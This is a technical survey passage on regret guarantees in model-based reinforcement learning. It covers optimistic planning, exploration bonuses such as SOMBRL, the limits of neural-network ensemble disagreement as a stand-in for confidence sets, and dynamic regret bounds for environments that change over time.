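A regret bound that assumes an oracle limits how much return the agent loses in the environment. It shows that the data are sufficient, and without such a bound even unlimited computing power might not help. But it doesn't limit computing time. In the earlier example, the bound for LC³, the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, becomes informative after about 64,000 episodes, and by then the agent has had to solve 64,000 problems of a kind that is NP-hard in general.

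The guarantee also applies only to an agent that uses the oracle's answers. If engineers replace the oracle with an approximate search, they need a new proof that covers the search's errors. The type of oracle a theorem assumes therefore matters. An ordinary planning oracle finds the best policy for one given model, and any good reinforcement learning algorithm can replace it by training in simulation, but an optimistic oracle must search over models as well as policies.

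### Bonuses in place of model sets

An agent can avoid the search over models by planning with one estimated model and a reward bonus, as UCBVI does in episodic problems. Qian, Fruit and colleagues, in *Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Discrete and Continuous Average Reward MDPs*, extend this to agents that run without resets. Their algorithm, SCAL+, needs an upper limit c on the span. If rewards are at most r_max and the agent has tried an action N times in a state, the bonus is

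(c + r_max)·√( ln(20SAN/δ) / N ) + c/(N + 1).

The factor c appears because an error in the transition probabilities can affect all the rewards that follow. With 20 states, 4 actions, c = 10, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bonus is still 1.46 after 1,000 tries, more than the largest possible reward. SCAL+ has the same order of regret as the version that searches over models, as long as c isn't much larger than the diameter. If c is too large, SCAL+ may do worse, because the other version's regret also adapts to the diameter. Qian and colleagues also obtained the first implementable algorithm with a regret bound for continuous average-reward problems, by dividing the continuous state into intervals. Its regret is of order T^(3/4) if the state is one-dimensional and rewards and transition probabilities change at a limited rate along it.

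For linear mixtures, *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) gives each action a bonus that covers the most favorable weights for that action alone. In effect, the planner may use a different θ at every step, as in the second row of the lift example. This makes the plan somewhat more optimistic than necessary, but allows the planner to compute it with ordinary backups. The backups still sum over all possible next states, so the method is practical only when there aren't too many.

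Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, object that a bonus leaves an unreliable reward estimate at full weight. Their algorithm scores each action by

(1 − P)·(estimated reward) + P·(epistemic uncertainty),

where P is the action's uncertainty as a fraction of the maximum. If the uncertainty falls like 1/√N, the estimated reward has a weight of 75% after 16 tries and 90% after 100. The planner then runs ordinary value iteration. For tabular problems with discounted rewards, EUBRL matches the best possible order of regret once T exceeds S³A/(1 − discount factor), leaving out constants and logarithms. For 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, that is 80 million steps.

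### Planning less, or for one model

Even in the tabular setting, an agent can save computation by planning only for the states it visits. The algorithm in *Tight Regret Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Greedy Policies* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2019) starts with the highest possible value for every state. At each step, the agent makes one optimistic backup for its current state, stores the result if it is lower than before, and takes the action that looks best. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and at most 3 next states per action, this takes on the order of 240 operations per episode, compared with 24,000 for full planning, and the regret is of the same order.

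This works because unfinished planning leaves the stored values too high, so the agent visits the overrated states and lowers their values. Each of the SH values starts at no more than H and can only fall. An agent that knows the true model and plans this way therefore has expected regret of at most SH², or 40,000 in the example, however long it runs.

For linear systems with quadratic costs, engineers can handle the confidence set with a *Lagrangian*, which replaces a constraint with a penalty for violating it. Sukhija and colleagues credit Abeille and Lazaric with proving in 2020 that, for these systems, searching over a confidence set is dual to maximizing reward and uncertainty together.

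Posterior sampling needs only an ordinary planner because it plans for a single model, but drawing that model exactly is often intractable for nonlinear dynamics. H-UCRL's hallucinated controls also allow an ordinary planner, but for a simulated humanoid with 67 state coordinates, the planner would have to choose 67 more numbers at each step, in addition to the 21 motor controls.

### SOMBRL

SOMBRL, which Sukhija and colleagues published in November 2025, is a bonus method for continuous control. The agent plans with the mean model μ and chooses the policy with the highest expected total of

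reward + λ·‖σ(s,a)‖,

where ‖σ‖ is the length of the vector of epistemic uncertainties, one for each state coordinate. The planner doesn't search over models or need any extra controls.

With a large enough λ, this score is at least the true return for every policy, even though the mean model isn't optimistic. By the value-difference identity, the mean model's prediction for a policy differs from the true return by the sum of the one-step errors, which can be taken along the path the policy follows in the mean model. As in the analysis of LC³, Gaussian noise limits each error's effect, here to the maximum return times the error divided by the noise's standard deviation σ₀. A calibrated model limits each error to a multiple of σ, so the gap is at most λ times the total uncertainty along the predicted path, which is the amount SOMBRL adds.

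The proof sets

λ = C·H·(1 + √d)·β/σ₀,

where d is the number of state coordinates, β is the multiplier for the error bars, and C is the larger of the maximum reward and a constant that limits the kernel. For C = 1, H = 20, d = 4, β = 2 and σ₀ = 0.1, λ is 1,200. An uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step then adds 12 to a return that can't exceed 20. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues treat λ as a setting to tune, and for most of their experiments they used an automatic method.

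The regret in one episode is at most (2λ + λ²) times the total uncertainty along the real path. The λ² appears because the planner adds up uncertainty along its predicted path, where the total may differ from the total on the real one. Since λ grows like the square root of the information gain Γ_K, the regret over K episodes is of order

Γ_K^(3/2)·√K,

leaving out a factor of H³. This is larger than the bound for LC³ by a factor of √Γ_K, but it avoids the exponential factor in H-UCRL's bound. For rough dynamics it may guarantee nothing. With a Matérn 5/2 kernel and four state and action coordinates, it grows like K^1.17. Sukhija and colleagues also prove bounds for discounted rewards and for agents that never reset.

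In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, SOMBRL did better than H-UCRL and took about a third of the computing time. Sukhija and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL did worse because its optimization problem is harder. With neural networks, SOMBRL learned to control the humanoid and solved tasks with rare rewards on which greedy planning failed.

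For control from images, they added the uncertainty term to the world-model agent Dreamer. The two versions performed about equally on most tasks, but the optimistic version did better on spinning an object with a robotic finger and on the Atari game Venture, where plain Dreamer never scored. When the researchers penalized large actions, plain Dreamer failed at the finger task and at balancing a pole on a cart, while the optimistic version achieved much higher returns.

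They also tested SOMBRL on a real radio-controlled car that had to drift into a parking space and received a reward only near the goal. SOMBRL learned the maneuver in 20 episodes. The same method without the uncertainty term succeeded in one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the starting position. In simulation, the two methods did equally well when the reward rose steadily toward the goal, so the advantage depended on how hard the reward was to find. The regret theorem covers neural networks only if they are calibrated, and these experiments didn't establish that they were.

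### When the planner stops at a local optimum

SOMBRL still has to find the best policy for its score, and with neural networks the search may end at a local optimum. Let Ṽ be the highest return the optimistic problem allows and V̂ the return promised by the plan that the search finds. The regret then has three parts:

V* − V^π = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π).

The middle part is the planner's shortfall. At step t, UCRL2 plans until its shortfall is at most 1/√t, which adds only order √T to the regret over T steps. A constant shortfall of 0.01 per episode can add 10,000 to the regret over a million episodes.

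More data may not correct a planner's failure to find the optimistic plan. Suppose route A returns 0.5 and route B returns 0.8, and the confidence set correctly allows up to 0.85 for B. But B requires a precise series of turns, and the planner misses it. The robot takes A and learns nothing about B, so the next search starts from the same model of B and can fail in the same way. While this continues, the robot loses 0.3 per trip, just as it would if the confidence set had wrongly excluded B. If each search starts from a random point and has a 1% chance of finding B, the robot first takes B after about 100 trips on average and has lost about 30 by then.

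## Can disagreement between neural networks replace a confidence set?

Nobody can prove that a neural network's error bars contain the true dynamics, so engineers usually train several networks and use the spread of their predictions instead. The spread often shows where the agent lacks data. It can't fully replace a confidence set, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction.

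### How an ensemble produces error bars

The standard design is the *probabilistic ensemble*. Each network trains on its own resampled version of the data and predicts the mean and noise level of a normal distribution over the next state. Curi and colleagues resample by drawing the number of copies of each transition from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, separately for each network. Each network therefore gets no copies of about 37% of the transitions and multiple copies of about 26%. The networks usually make similar predictions where they have plenty of data and different ones where they have little.

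Suppose five networks predict that a robot will move 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 meters. The prediction μ is their average, 1.0, and the epistemic uncertainty σ is their standard deviation, 0.14. If the robot actually moves 1.5 meters on average, μ is off by 0.5, and H-UCRL would need a multiplier β of at least 3.5 for the interval μ ± βσ to contain the true value. If all five networks had predicted 1.0, σ would be zero and no multiplier would be large enough.

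For very wide networks that differ only in their random starting weights, there is a formula for the spread. Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, give the variance of an infinitely large ensemble at an input x as

Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X)·Θ(X,X)⁻¹·Θ(X,x),

where X stands for the training inputs and Θ measures how similar two inputs are to the network. With a single training input, Θ(x,x) = 1 for both inputs and a similarity of 0.9, the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. As with a Gaussian process, the error bar doesn't depend on the observed outcomes. In practical ensembles, resampling makes the spread depend somewhat on the outcomes, but it doesn't remove errors that all the networks share.

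The calibration that the regret proof assumes is therefore still missing. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes obtaining a model with provably good calibration as a challenging open question, especially for data unlike the training data, and uses an ensemble as a heuristic. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that without calibration, epistemic uncertainty doesn't provably guide exploration.

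### What recalibration can correct

Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker definition of calibration, based on frequencies. Events that the model gives a 90% probability should happen 90% of the time. If a model's 90% intervals contain only 70% of the outcomes in held-out data, recalibration widens them until they contain 90%. On the Half-Cheetah running task, recalibration helped their agent match the leading method of the time with half as much data.

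Recalibration works well if the error bars are too narrow by a similar factor everywhere. But suppose they are ±0.1 meters everywhere, and the model is off by 0.05 meters on 95% of the held-out transitions and by 1 meter on the other 5%, all near a stairwell. These bars have exactly the right overall coverage for 95% intervals, but they never contain the true outcome near the stairwell. The designers would have to make all the bars ten times as wide to cover those errors, and the robot would waste time exploring places the model already predicts well.

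Calibrating predictions over several steps doesn't always improve control. *HopCast* (2025) compared its multi-step method with probabilistic ensembles in the same type of planning agent, and the ensembles did better on a cart-pole task and on reaching with a seven-jointed arm.

### Why five networks were too few to sample from

In Curi and colleagues' pendulum experiments, H-UCRL worked well with five networks, but posterior sampling failed with the same five, probably because it had to follow a single network for the whole episode instead of switching between them.

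Suppose a path has 20 steps, and each network makes an independent error at each step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter. A planner that shifts every step by one standard deviation in its favor gains 20 centimeters over the path. The most optimistic of five networks gains only about 5 centimeters on average, and the most optimistic of 100 gains about 11, because each network's errors partly cancel across the steps.

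Osband and Van Roy criticized UCRL2 for adding up errors in this way, since an accurate posterior would let them cancel. But a handful of networks approximates a posterior poorly, and the extra optimism can make up for the missing variety. Curi and colleagues suspect that their ensembles gave adequate one-step error bars but contained too few distinct models of the whole environment. They saw the same problem with approximate Gaussian processes and describe building a sufficiently varied posterior for large problems as an open question.

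### How many models are enough in linear problems?

*Ensemble sampling* replaces the posterior in posterior sampling with a fixed number of models. Each model starts from its own random weights and fits the observed rewards plus its own random noise. At each step, the agent picks one model at random and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under that model. Theorists have studied how many models this method needs when the reward is linear in d features and there is no changing state.

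*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) proves that d/2 models can be too few for a problem with d features. In its example, an action is any vector of length at most 1, and with probability at least one half, the regret is at least T/4 for every number of steps T. The agent only takes actions that are combinations of the models' starting vectors. With ten features and five models, it therefore never explores half of the dimensions, and collecting more data can't help because all the data come from the other half.

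Using 2,000·d·ln(T/δ) models is provably enough for regret of order d^(3/2)√T, the usual rate for posterior sampling in these problems. For d = 10, T = 1 million steps and δ = 0.05, that is about 336,000 models, although the constant is probably much larger than necessary. With that many models, there is a high probability that at least a tenth of them are optimistic enough at every step. The proof relies on this instead of a guarantee that every plan is optimistic.

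Earlier results were weaker. The bound in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) required an ensemble that grew in proportion to T. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reduced the size to order d ln T, but its regret bound was about a factor of d larger than the 2026 bound. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) achieves the d^(3/2)√T rate with only about d ln d + d ln ln T models. Its algorithm redraws the models' random noise whenever the agent has collected substantially more information. For d = 10 and a trillion steps, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of models from 276 to 56. Janz and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for nonlinear models.

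### Where disagreement tracks error

Disagreement is most useful when the state is a short list of physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) reports that disagreement is high in roughly the same places as the model's error, provided the networks are flexible enough to represent the dynamics. The paper's agents stop a simulated path when disagreement exceeds a threshold or too much uncertainty has built up along the path. With this method, a small unicycle robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional controller. The agent used disagreement to stay where its model was reliable, so its success doesn't show that disagreement is a good guide for optimism.

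The better evidence for that comes from H-UCRL and SOMBRL, which both solved tasks with rare rewards where greedy planning failed. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) reports similar gains with HOT-GP, which combines a neural network's prediction with a Gaussian process for the uncertainty. At each simulated step, HOT-GP draws a reward from the upper part of the predicted range, then uses the expected next state given that reward.

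On a reaching task with rare rewards, HOT-GP learned much faster than an ensemble that was optimistic about rewards in the same way. But the ensemble also ignored how rewards and next states are related, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the ensemble's error bars. When a robot had to visit as many valuable places as possible, HOT-GP did better than H-UCRL with the same type of model. Bayrooti and colleagues suspect that H-UCRL planned for states the robot couldn't reach. This can happen because H-UCRL may shift each coordinate of the state separately within its error bar. HOT-GP did worse when it simulated five steps at a time instead of one, which they attribute to accumulating model errors.

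### Imagined paths that return to familiar places

Agents that learn from camera images usually compress what they have seen into a *latent state*, a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns. The model then predicts the next latent state instead of the next image, as in Dreamer.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task and a million steps per run. For each run, they trained five networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. They picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and used the model to generate ten 50-step paths from each. To measure the error, they decoded the predicted body positions and compared them with the positions that the same actions produced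 in the simulator.

The error grew along the imagined paths from both kinds of starting state. From familiar starts, disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, it was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, although the error kept growing. The imagined paths had apparently drifted back to situations that were common in the training data. For example, if a warehouse robot started to slip at the top of a staircase, such a model might predict that a few steps later the robot would be driving along an ordinary corridor, and all five networks would agree about the corridor.

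The models also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest this is because the familiar situations were often ones where the agent was doing well. When the models received a real observation at every step, their reward predictions were accurate.

The evidence for the drift itself is qualitative, since it comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states. For comparison, Berger and colleagues plotted an ensemble that predicts physical states directly. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its members continued to disagree strongly, which correctly indicated the error.

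### Disagreement away from the training data

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the rank correlation between the disagreement among five networks and their prediction error. The networks predict the future of a simulated running robot from the features of a shared image encoder, which stayed fixed during training. A rank correlation of 1 means that predictions with more disagreement always have larger errors, and 0 means no such relationship.

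The correlation was 0.678 in situations produced by a policy trained for the task. Under random actions it was 0.027, with an interval from −0.029 to 0.080. In a follow-up test, both unfamiliar starting situations and unfamiliar actions weakened the relationship. Optimistic plans aren't random, but they can also lead an agent away from its earlier data, where reliable error bars matter most.

In tests of two other types of model that covered both familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlation was 0.776 for TD-MPC2 and 0.417 for LeWorldModel. Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking for the original networks but reduced the correlations to 0.756 for TD-MPC2 and 0.388 for LeWorldModel.

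### When all the networks ignore the same thing

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether disagreement rises when the physics changes. They trained three networks on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, again using a fixed image encoder. They ran 200 episodes with and without a physics change partway through and compared one-step predictions. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied three quantities. The observed prediction error is the difference between the predicted image features and those of the next real image.

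| Change | Error in block position | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | No real change | – | 1.13 |

The networks could not have predicted the shove, but their disagreement was still only 0.74 times its normal level two steps later, when the images showed the displaced block. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal episodes went off in only 2% of episodes with a slippery floor.

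The networks received three consecutive images, which in principle was enough to detect that the block was sliding. But in the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, and friction never changed. The current image and action were therefore almost enough to predict the next image, and the networks never learned to use the block's earlier motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, the prediction error on the slippery floor hardly changed. They argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because networks that all ignore the earlier motion can't disagree about how it affects the next image.

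Under normal conditions, disagreement ranked errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of an imagined path. Disagreement kept rising along these paths, unlike in Berger and colleagues' experiments, so the drift back to familiar situations may depend on the type of model.

The study covers one task and one type of model, and its three networks were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the published model they were based on. But the published model didn't account for the block's motion either, so short training doesn't explain that result.

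### Which part of the regret proof fails

H-UCRL's theorem assumes that the dynamics never change, so it doesn't cover a floor that becomes slippery partway through. But the same problem could affect a robot in an unchanging building if one corridor is slippery and the robot's networks don't use the signs of it in their predictions.

The table lists each failure with the proof step it breaks. As before, Ṽ is the model's predicted value, V* the optimal value and V^π the true value of the chosen policy. Every row concerns optimism except the last, which concerns posterior sampling.

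| Failure | What no longer holds | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| All networks underrate the best route and agree about it | Ṽ is at least V* | The agent never tries the route |
| Disagreement falls along an imagined path while the error grows | Uncertainty limits Ṽ − V^π | The agent is confident in a plan that will fail |
| Disagreement stays high because of irrelevant differences, such as lighting | Uncertainty shrinks quickly with data | The agent explores without learning anything useful |
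| The ensemble has too few models to sample from | V* − Ṽ averages zero | The agent never explores some of its options |

The second failure can also cause the first in methods like SOMBRL, whose bonus adds up the uncertainty along the predicted path. If disagreement falls too early, the bonus may be too small to make up for an underestimated return, and the agent may reject a good plan.

Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal some of these errors. In Khan and Šiljak's test, the observed prediction error rose after each of the three physical changes listed in the table. But an agent can make this comparison only on paths it has taken, so the comparison can't reveal that its networks have wrongly ruled out a good plan.

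## What do the bounds promise when the environment keeps changing?

The regret proofs assume a fixed environment, where old observations remain valid. In a real warehouse, floors wear down, motors weaken and people move the shelves. An agent can still have sublinear regret if the total amount of change grows slowly enough. But if the environment drifts at a steady rate, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, and the agent may keep having bad episodes indefinitely.

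### Why old data mislead

An error bar narrows as observations accumulate, even if they predate a change in the environment. Suppose the robot has taken route A 10,000 times, with an average return of 0.5, and knows that route C returns 0.4. Then a new conveyor belt gets in the way, and A's return falls to 0.2. If an optimistic robot averages over all its trips and uses the same 95% Hoeffding interval as before, it takes A about 5,850 more times before switching to C. This loses about 1,170 in return compared with switching immediately. By then it estimates A's return at 0.389 with a margin of 0.011, an interval that excludes the true value. If it used only its last 1,000 trips, it would switch after about 480 trips and lose about 95.

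Improvements are harder to notice. If the robot has given up on route B and B's return then rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the robot can't learn of the change from trips along A. It has to forget its old trips along B, so that B looks uncertain again and worth another try. If B hasn't improved, each round of forgetting and retrying adds about 9.4 to the robot's regret, as in the original two-route example.

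*DARLING* (2026) points out that a window of recent data works well only if its length suits the speed of the changes, and that designers usually don't know this speed.

### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

*Dynamic regret* compares the agent with the best policy for each moment. In episodic problems, it is the sum over episodes of V*ₖ − V^πₖ, where both values refer to the environment as it is in episode k. For an agent that runs without end, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2020) compares the reward at each step with the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stayed as it is at that step.

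The *variation budget* B limits the total change. It is the sum of two parts:

B_r = Σ over t of the largest |r_{t+1}(s,a) − r_t(s,a)|, and

B_p = Σ over t of the largest Σ over s′ of |p_{t+1}(s′|s,a) − p_t(s′|s,a)|,

where "largest" refers to all states and actions. If the chance of slipping on a wet patch rises from 10% to 30%, this uses up 0.4 of the budget, because the chance of not slipping falls by as much. The amount is the same whether the rise takes a minute or a year. A hundred patches that change at the same step also use 0.4 together, but if they change one after another, they use 40.

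### Starting over on a schedule

The simplest way to forget outdated data is to delete everything at regular intervals and restart UCRL2. Suppose the environment changes suddenly ℓ times and the agent divides its T steps into n equal stretches. At most ℓ stretches contain a change, and the regret in each of these can be as large as its length, for a total of at most ℓT/n. In each of the other stretches, the regret is at most of order c√(T/n), where c = DS√A, so their total is at most of order c√(nT). Choosing n to minimize the sum of the two totals gives a regret bound proportional to ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

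With 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and ten changes in a billion steps, the best schedule has about 136 stretches. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on average loss per step is then 0.22, compared with 0.013 in a fixed environment.

If the environment drifts continuously, it changes during every stretch. For this case, Ortner, Gajane and Auer proved a bound of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for an algorithm that restarts, but Cheung and colleagues point out that this algorithm needs to know how much the environment varies within each stretch.

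### When a window mixes two environments

Cheung and colleagues' own algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, uses a sliding window. It works like UCRL2, with three changes:

1. It estimates rewards and transition probabilities only from the W steps before the current epoch.
2. It ends an epoch when the step number is a multiple of W, or when the epoch has at least as many visits to some state and action as the window before it.
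3. It widens the confidence set for the transition probabilities by a fixed amount η.

The widening solves a problem that arises only when there is a changing state. Suppose a robot moves between two halls through a door with two buttons on each side. At any time, one button on each side opens the door and the other does nothing. The robot can always cross in one step by pressing the working button, so the diameter is 1, but the buttons occasionally swap roles.

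In an unlucky run with three swaps, the robot can press the dead button almost every time. In its data from a window of 4 million steps, each of the four buttons then works at most once in about a million presses. Crossing takes about a million steps in the estimated model. For a run of a billion steps and δ = 0.05, it takes about 100 steps even in the most favorable model in the unwidened confidence set. In general, Cheung and colleagues prove that every model in the set can have a diameter of at least order √(W/ln W), although the true diameter never exceeds 1.

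This breaks the regret proof, which multiplies errors in the transition probabilities by the spread of values in the optimistic model. In a fixed environment, the confidence set contains the true MDP, which limits the spread to D. In the door example, the set contains no model with a small diameter, because the data mix two environments and no button seems to work in the mixture.

With η = 0.1, the set would allow each button at least a 6% chance of working, so the most favorable model would need only about 17 steps. The general proof considers two cases at the start of each epoch. If the widened set contains the current environment, the usual argument applies, and the widening adds a loss of order Dη per step. If it doesn't, the environment must have changed considerably within the window, which uses up some of the budget. The total loss from the second case is at most of order B_p·W/η.

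For the best choices of W and η, the dynamic regret is at most of order

D·B^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4),

where D is the largest diameter at any time and B is at least 1.

*Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an extended version of the paper, shows that a window is enough without widening if, for every pair of states, some single action always has at least a fixed chance of leading from one to the other. The door violates this condition because no button works all the time. Some inventory problems satisfy it under a mild condition on demand.

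### Steady drift

If the environment changes by b per step on average, then B = bT, and the bound becomes

D·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·b^(1/4)·T.

This bound is proportional to T, so the average loss it allows per step doesn't fall as T grows. Because of the fourth root, the bound is large even when the environment drifts slowly. For b = 0.0001, b^(1/4) is still 0.1. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on the average loss is then about 15 per step, although the agent can't lose more than 1 per step. The bound is informative only if b is below about two billionths.

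The loss persists because the best window has a fixed length, about 4,400 steps in this example, however long the agent runs. The agent therefore never has more than a few thousand usable observations for its 80 state-action pairs, and its error bars stop shrinking.

A better algorithm could reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that every algorithm has dynamic regret of at least order D^(2/3)·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in some changing tabular environment. Their proof divides the run into equal intervals and gives the agent a new hard problem in each.

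In a simple example, the robot has two routes, and every n trips chance decides which is better, by about 1/√n. This difference is too small to detect reliably in n trips, so the robot loses an amount of order 1/√n per trip. Each switch uses an amount of about 1/√n from the budget, or 1/n^(3/2) per trip. Setting this equal to the per-trip budget b gives an average loss of order b^(1/3) per trip. For b = 0.0001, n is about 464 and the average loss is of order 0.046 per trip.

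Bad episodes may therefore continue indefinitely. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the average loss stays at 0.05, then at least 4% of episodes lose more than 0.01, however long the robot runs. In a fixed environment, a Uniform-PAC algorithm would have only finitely many such episodes. Drift can be harmless, for example if the same route remains best, but the robot can't assume this in advance.

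### When nobody knows the budget

SWUCRL2-CW needs B to set its window and its widening. If the designers set both without knowing B, the factor B^(1/4) in the bound becomes B. The bound then grows in proportion to T once B reaches order T^(1/4), which is only about 32 for a million steps.

Cheung and colleagues therefore add a second learner in an algorithm called BORL. BORL divides the run into blocks, and the second learner treats each combination of W and η as an action. It picks a combination at the start of each block and receives the block's total reward at the end. BORL's bound is of the same order as the bound when B is known.

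*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, a method that can wrap around most optimistic algorithms. MASTER schedules copies of the base algorithm with different durations at random times and always follows the active copy with the shortest duration. Short copies start from scratch, so they may retry a route that has improved since the longer copies stopped using it. MASTER restarts everything if a copy earns much more than an earlier optimistic prediction, or if rewards fall far short of the predictions.

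For episodic problems, MASTER's dynamic regret is of order √(LT) or B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, where L is the number of changes plus one. This is the best possible dependence on L, B and T. With L = 10 and a billion steps, √(LT) is about 22 times smaller than L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the best order that fixed restart schedules and fixed windows can guarantee. Without episodes, MASTER's bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4) unless the algorithm is given the largest diameter.

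MASTER's tests for change hardly work in practice. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculate that neither test can trigger a restart in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps. For a million steps and δ = 0.05, the first test requires a difference of at least 19 between two numbers that lie between 0 and 1. The regret bound is uninformative until about 4 × 10¹⁴ steps. In simulations where there was no changing state but the environment occasionally changed suddenly, methods based on standard statistical tests for change consistently did better than MASTER.

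The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Order of dynamic regret | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| SWUCRL2-CW | D·B^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4) | B |
| BORL | Same as SWUCRL2-CW | Neither B nor D |
| MASTER with UCRL, no episodes | √(LT) or B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T (other factors omitted) | D |
| Lower bound, no episodes | D^(2/3)·(SAB)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | – |

Linear MDPs have similar bounds. Zhou and colleagues use restarts, while Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, gradually reduce the weight of old data. If each episode's weight shrinks by 1% per episode, data from 100 episodes ago count 37% as much as new data. Both methods have regret of order B^(1/4)·T^(3/4) when the agent doesn't know how the change is spread over time. Touati and Vincent also found an error in four earlier analyses of forgetting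 for linear rewards, and correcting it increases the effect of drift in those bounds.

### Forgetting less at each restart

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, prove a regret bound of order (SAB)^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3) for RestartQ-UCB, which learns action values directly and resets them to the maximum on a schedule. A full restart discards knowledge that may still be valid. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, change both how much the algorithm discards and when.

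A *partial restart* raises each learned value only by the most that the optimal value could have changed, given the budget. Suppose an action's learned value is 6, the maximum is 20, and the optimal value can have changed by at most 2. A partial restart raises the estimate to 8 instead of 20, so the agent needs less data to bring it back down.

*Adaptive restart* compares the expected total reward with and without restarting. Suppose that over one window of episodes the agent earned 200 while it was learning and 500 at its best, and that it now earns 400. Restarting loses 200 in the first window, while the agent relearns, and gains 100 in each later window, so it increases the total reward if more than three windows remain.

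Together, these two changes reduced dynamic regret by 74% compared with RestartQ-UCB in randomly generated MDPs, and by 45% in a task with sudden changes designed to be hard to explore. A third method, which resets only selected values and uses a different base algorithm, reduced it by 91% in that task, although it tended to do worse later in the run. These methods have no regret guarantee. The adaptive rule also reacts only when the agent's own reward falls, so it would miss an improvement on a route the robot no longer takes.

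### Drift in continuous systems

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, extend SOMBRL, the method that adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, to dynamics that change between episodes. A Gaussian process becomes more certain wherever it has data, even if the dynamics have changed since. For a model fitted to the last m episodes, they prove that the true dynamics lie within

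βσ + ξ·(total change during those m episodes)

of the prediction, with high probability. They measure change by the RKHS norm of the difference between successive dynamics. The factor ξ is 2k·√(m(1 + σ₀²)γ)/σ₀², where k is the kernel's maximum value, σ₀ the size of the noise and γ the information gain for m episodes.

The extra term can be large. With k = 1, σ₀ = 0.1, m = 20 and γ = 50, ξ is about 6,400. A total change of 0.001 then adds 6.4 to an error bar, even though σ can't exceed 1.

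But the agent doesn't need to know this term to plan. When Iten and colleagues convert it into a limit on the error in predicted returns, the limit is the same for every policy, so including it wouldn't affect which policy looks best. The agent can maximize the same score as SOMBRL, using only recent data. R-OMBRL deletes all data every p episodes, and SW-OMBRL keeps only the last p. For both, dynamic regret over K episodes is at most of order

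K·√(γ³/p) + γ·p^(3/2)·P,

where γ is now the information gain for p episodes and P is the total change over the whole run. A larger p gives the model more data but makes the data more outdated.

SOMBRL keeps all its data, which corresponds to p = K. The second term is then at least K once P reaches 1/√K, so over 10,000 episodes a total change of 0.01 makes the bound uninformative. If p instead grows roughly like √K, regret is of order γ^(11/8)·(1 + P)·K^(3/4), where γ now covers all K episodes. This is sublinear for smooth kernels if P grows only like ln K. Under steady drift, with P = bK, the best p is again a constant. For b = 0.0001 it is about 58 episodes, and the bound on the average loss is about 0.18, leaving out γ and other factors. As in the tabular bound, this loss is proportional to b^(1/4).

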